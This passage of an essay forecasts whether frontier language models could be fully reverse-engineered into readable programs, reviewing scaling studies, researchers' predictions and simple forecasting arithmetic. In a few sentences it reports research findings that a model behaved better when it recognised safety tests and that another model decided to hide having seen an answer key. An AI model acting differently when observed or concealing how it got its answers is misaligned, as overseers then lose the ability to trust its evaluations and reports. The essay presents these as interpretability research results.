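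Models also write long chains of reasoning and call tools before they answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists random sampling, long exchanges and tool calls among the reasons to think that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. If a transcription agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, as the forecast requires, and the mismatches are independent, the chance that both choose the same 14 tokens in a row is 0.95^14, or about 49%. After the first mismatch, each continues from a different text. The transcription could still be a good substitute, because different wording often leads to the same answer. But an auditor who wants to know why a model deleted a file at its fortieth step needs a copy that also gets to that deletion.

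### Are larger models easier to read?

The attention programs seem to support the idea that models become more readable as they grow, which would make transcribing them easier. Their average overlap with the real heads rises from GPT-2 small to TinyLlama, and again from TinyLlama to Llama-3B. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more heads, so each head can have a narrower and simpler job.

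The first increase may come from the scoring. Each head is matched with the best of all the programs written for its model, which apparently means 144 candidates in GPT-2 and 704 in TinyLlama. With more candidates, the best match improves even if the heads are no simpler. When Hayes and colleagues scored each head only against the program written for it, TinyLlama's average was well below GPT-2's. The number of heads can't explain the second increase, because Llama-3B has fewer heads (672) than TinyLlama (704). According to an appendix, a few recurring programs dominate nearly all of Llama-3B, generally with moderate fits. These programs seem to match the general type of pattern but not the particular variant.

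Shabalin and Piotrowski's results look encouraging at first as well. The share of transcoder features that copy single neurons rises with model size. These figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Features that copy a neuron | Share of all features | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
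| Qwen 3 1.7B | 6,144 | 7,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 17,408 | 19,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |

They attribute the rise in Gemma to larger models having more neurons but the same number of transcoder features. The growth in neurons accounts for the whole increase in Qwen, where the number of neurons and the number of features that copy them both grew a little under threefold. In Gemma, the neurons grew threefold and the copies more than sixfold. The 27B model's neurons can supply only about 43,000 distinct features, counting positive and negative activations separately, so more than half of its 97,000 copies must be duplicates. Whether or not it is a duplicate, a feature that copies a neuron is only as readable as that neuron.

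The best evidence comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, in which Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that separately trained models have in common. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match. Untrained networks produced few such pairs and no trend with size.

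In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights, the number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls by 60%. The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others continued to respond to mixtures of things. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and the rest are mixed together in the remaining neurons.

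When two models share a neuron, its label might carry over from one to the next. But a full symbolic rewrite also has to describe the neurons that aren't shared, and these are a growing majority.

Other evidence is limited. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which making neurons less specialised improved performance and another in which specialisation and capacity rose together. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that the quality of feature labels varied much more between layers in a 27-billion-weight model than in a 9-billion-weight one. Madsen and colleagues found that, among models trained to use named concepts, larger ones identified the concepts more accurately, but this concerns only the final step of the computation. Larger models contain more readable parts, but the evidence does not show that a larger share of the model is readable.

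### What researchers predict

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, contains the best-known dated prediction. Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. His main evidence was the speed of recent progress. By 2025 Anthropic could trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of its concepts, and nobody could do either a year earlier. He admitted that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were a small fraction of the total, since even a small model might have a billion concepts.

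Amodei's goal is much easier than transcription, because a scan can reveal a fault without explaining everything around it. The goal's current status is unclear. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that all the company's recent system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) include evidence from interpretability, but it doesn't mention the 2027 goal. The company has retired a separate alignment goal in its current form while it reconsiders which goals work best. Using interpretability in every assessment is a real change from 2025, but it doesn't show what share of problems the methods catch.

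Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding models but doesn't estimate when it will be reached. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which shows programmers what a program is doing, while print statements give only a few clues at a time and can easily mislead them. Gao also argues that a safety method people understand is more likely to keep working on new kinds of model, or at least to give warning before it fails. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" needed more than two dozen attention heads. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of similar difficulty with about six neurons and attention channels, which are small parts of heads. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable GPT-1, which could teach researchers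 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

This plan would have to speed up enormously to reach the frontier. GPT-1 dates from 2018, and Gao acknowledges that the isolated circuits are cleaner than the rest of the model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that only about 10–15% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed its test, though only about 1% did in an ordinary model. One commenter on Gao's post thought "promising" should mean an approach that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. The plan may well be promising by that standard, but it is unlikely to deliver a frontier model by 2030.

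The Google DeepMind team drew a different lesson from the same record. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that their approximation error "shows no signs of going away". It also saw no sign that models trained to be readable would become cheap enough for the frontier. The essay's main example of a better approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misbehaviour in safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a single direction, found by comparing two prompts, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand most of the model, and sparse autoencoders worked no better. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with the team's Neel Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had is "probably dead".

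The team's decision is evidence mainly about the next few years, because the team wants results within about ten years and says it can't rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with more time and investment. Gao replies that many practical methods will eventually break, and that people who don't know why a method works won't know when it has stopped working. That is a good reason to want a transcription, but it isn't evidence that one will be produced. The team's decision makes a transcription slightly less likely, because few other teams have access to a frontier model's weights.

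In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and a co-author make a more fundamental criticism, arguing that scientists don't explain complex systems from the smallest parts upward. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph. A full transcription avoids this objection because people could still search it usefully if it filled hundreds of gigabytes. Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short account loses the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones. The long tail of skills described earlier supports the same conclusion.

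Lucius Bushnaq argued the opposite in a 2023 debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He reasoned that a network with more weights than training examples could memorise the examples, so if it does well on new ones, it must have learned something simpler than its weights suggest. He therefore expected people to find a shorter program that does exactly what the network does, and eventually to write a decent language model in Python without any training. But current language models usually train on far more tokens than they have weights. Steerling-8B, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per weight. Success on new text then supports a much weaker conclusion, that the model is simpler than its training data. Bushnaq also pointed out that many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so the weights overstate a network's complexity. This is a better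 argument that a shorter description exists, but that description might not be readable.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that writing a new program with help from language models would be easier than reverse-engineering an old network. Such a program might replace the network but would not be a transcription of it.

Some newer methods move away from transcription. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes networks that learn to translate another model's activations into plain English. The translations can reveal useful things, such as a model's decision to hide that it had seen an answer key, but the translator is itself a network that nobody can read.

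None of these writers gives a probability or a date for a full transcription, and there seems to be no public bet or forecasting-market question about one.

### Forecasting from a short record

Reference-class forecasting starts with how often similar attempts have succeeded and then adjusts for what is different this time. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which attempts count as similar. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, shows how much. If something hasn't happened in $n$ years, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next $m$ years as

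$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks for 38 years without transcribing any of the largest networks of the day. The formula therefore gives a probability of 4/43, or 9%, that they will do so in the next four years, and 10/49, or 20%, in the next ten. If we instead start counting in 2025, when researchers first ran sentences in place of part of a language model, $n$ is about 2 and the probabilities are 57% and 77%. The second pair is plainly too high, because the formula ignores how much work remains and gives a high probability to any goal that people have only just started to pursue.

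The choice of reference class should depend on whether a program can score a transcription's readability as reliably as it can measure fidelity. AI agents improve quickly at tasks that a program can score, so if it can, fast progress elsewhere in AI is a fair guide. Otherwise, the history of rule extraction and expert systems is more relevant.

The obvious trend to extrapolate is the number of weights that researchers have replaced with symbols, which reached about 165 million when Tan and colleagues replaced four MLP blocks in 2026. The table shows how long it would take, from two starting points, to reach 1.5 trillion weights, the low end of Li's estimate for GPT-5.5.

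| Earlier point | Growth per year | Years to reach 1.5 trillion | If the target also grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million weights, 2025 | 35-fold | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 weights, 1993 | 1.4-fold | 28 | Never |

Neither line shows a real trend, because each joins two experiments that used different methods. The count also ignores how much damage the replacements did. The sentences used as replacements in 2025 worked no better than deleting the block, while the 1993 rules reproduced nearly all of a network's answers.

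Measuring a useful trend would require applying the same method and the same score to a series of increasingly large models, as in Dravid and colleagues' study of shared neurons. The work on attention programs comes closest because it covers three models of increasing size, but the number of candidate programs also changed from model to model.
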